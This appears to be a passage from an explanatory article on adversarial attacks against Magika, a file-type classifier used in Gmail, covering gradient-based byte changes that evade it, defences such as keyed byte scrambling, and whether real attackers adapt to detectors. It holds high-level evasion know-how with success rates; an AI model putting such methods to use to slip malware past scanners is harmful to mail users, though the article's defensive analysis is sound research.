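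Nasr and colleagues accept that real attackers seldom use gradients, which they say are rarely the easiest way to reach a goal. Gradients may have been the easiest way to get malware past Gmail, because the alternative was to rewrite the malware until a specialised scanner no longer recognised it, which takes a lot of skilled work. The paper doesn't report that any criminal had used the weakness.

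As a defence, the team retrained Magika from a different random starting point, which cut the attack's success rate with ten changed bytes from about 90% to 35%. But an attacker who trained several substitute models could recover most of that loss. Retraining an intrusion detector daily might therefore also give less protection against an attacker who doesn't rely on a single outdated copy. The team also tried adversarial training, which lowered accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to 97% when it covered ten changed bytes, and to below 90% when it covered fifteen.

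The defence that worked best uses one step of a standard encryption method to scramble a file's bytes with a secret key before the model reads them. Against this defence, an attacker who trained 512 substitute models and changed 50 bytes succeeded only 20% of the time. The scrambling adds less than a microsecond per file, and Gmail has adopted it.

The drop from 90% to 20% doesn't measure the effect of scrambling alone, because the first attacker had the actual model and the second had only substitutes. The defence follows Kerckhoffs's principle, since the simulated attacker knew the method and lacked only the key. An attacker who obtained the key or could send Gmail a very large number of test files might still succeed. A malware author can also change more than 50 bytes.

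### Rare gradients, common adaptation

People who say that real attackers don't justify the effort may mean that gradient-based attacks are rare, or that few attackers adapt to a detector. The evidence for the first claim is reasonably good. Apruzzese and colleagues found simple tricks in the phishing records, and only one of the eight cases Raff and colleagues found was criminal, and it didn't depend on gradients. Some gradient-based attacks may have gone unnoticed, but most attackers have easier options.

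The second claim is much harder to defend. Phishers blur logos to evade software that reads them, and spammers have changed their methods in response to filters since the early 2000s. These attackers adapt by guessing and seeing what gets through. Even Montaruli's optimised attack on phishing detectors needed only the detectors' scores, not their gradients.

If attackers can't get a copy of the model, a designer who accepts only the first claim can reasonably leave gradient-based attacks out of her threat model. She still has to find out what happens when an attacker edits a malicious input, sees that the detector blocked it and tries again.
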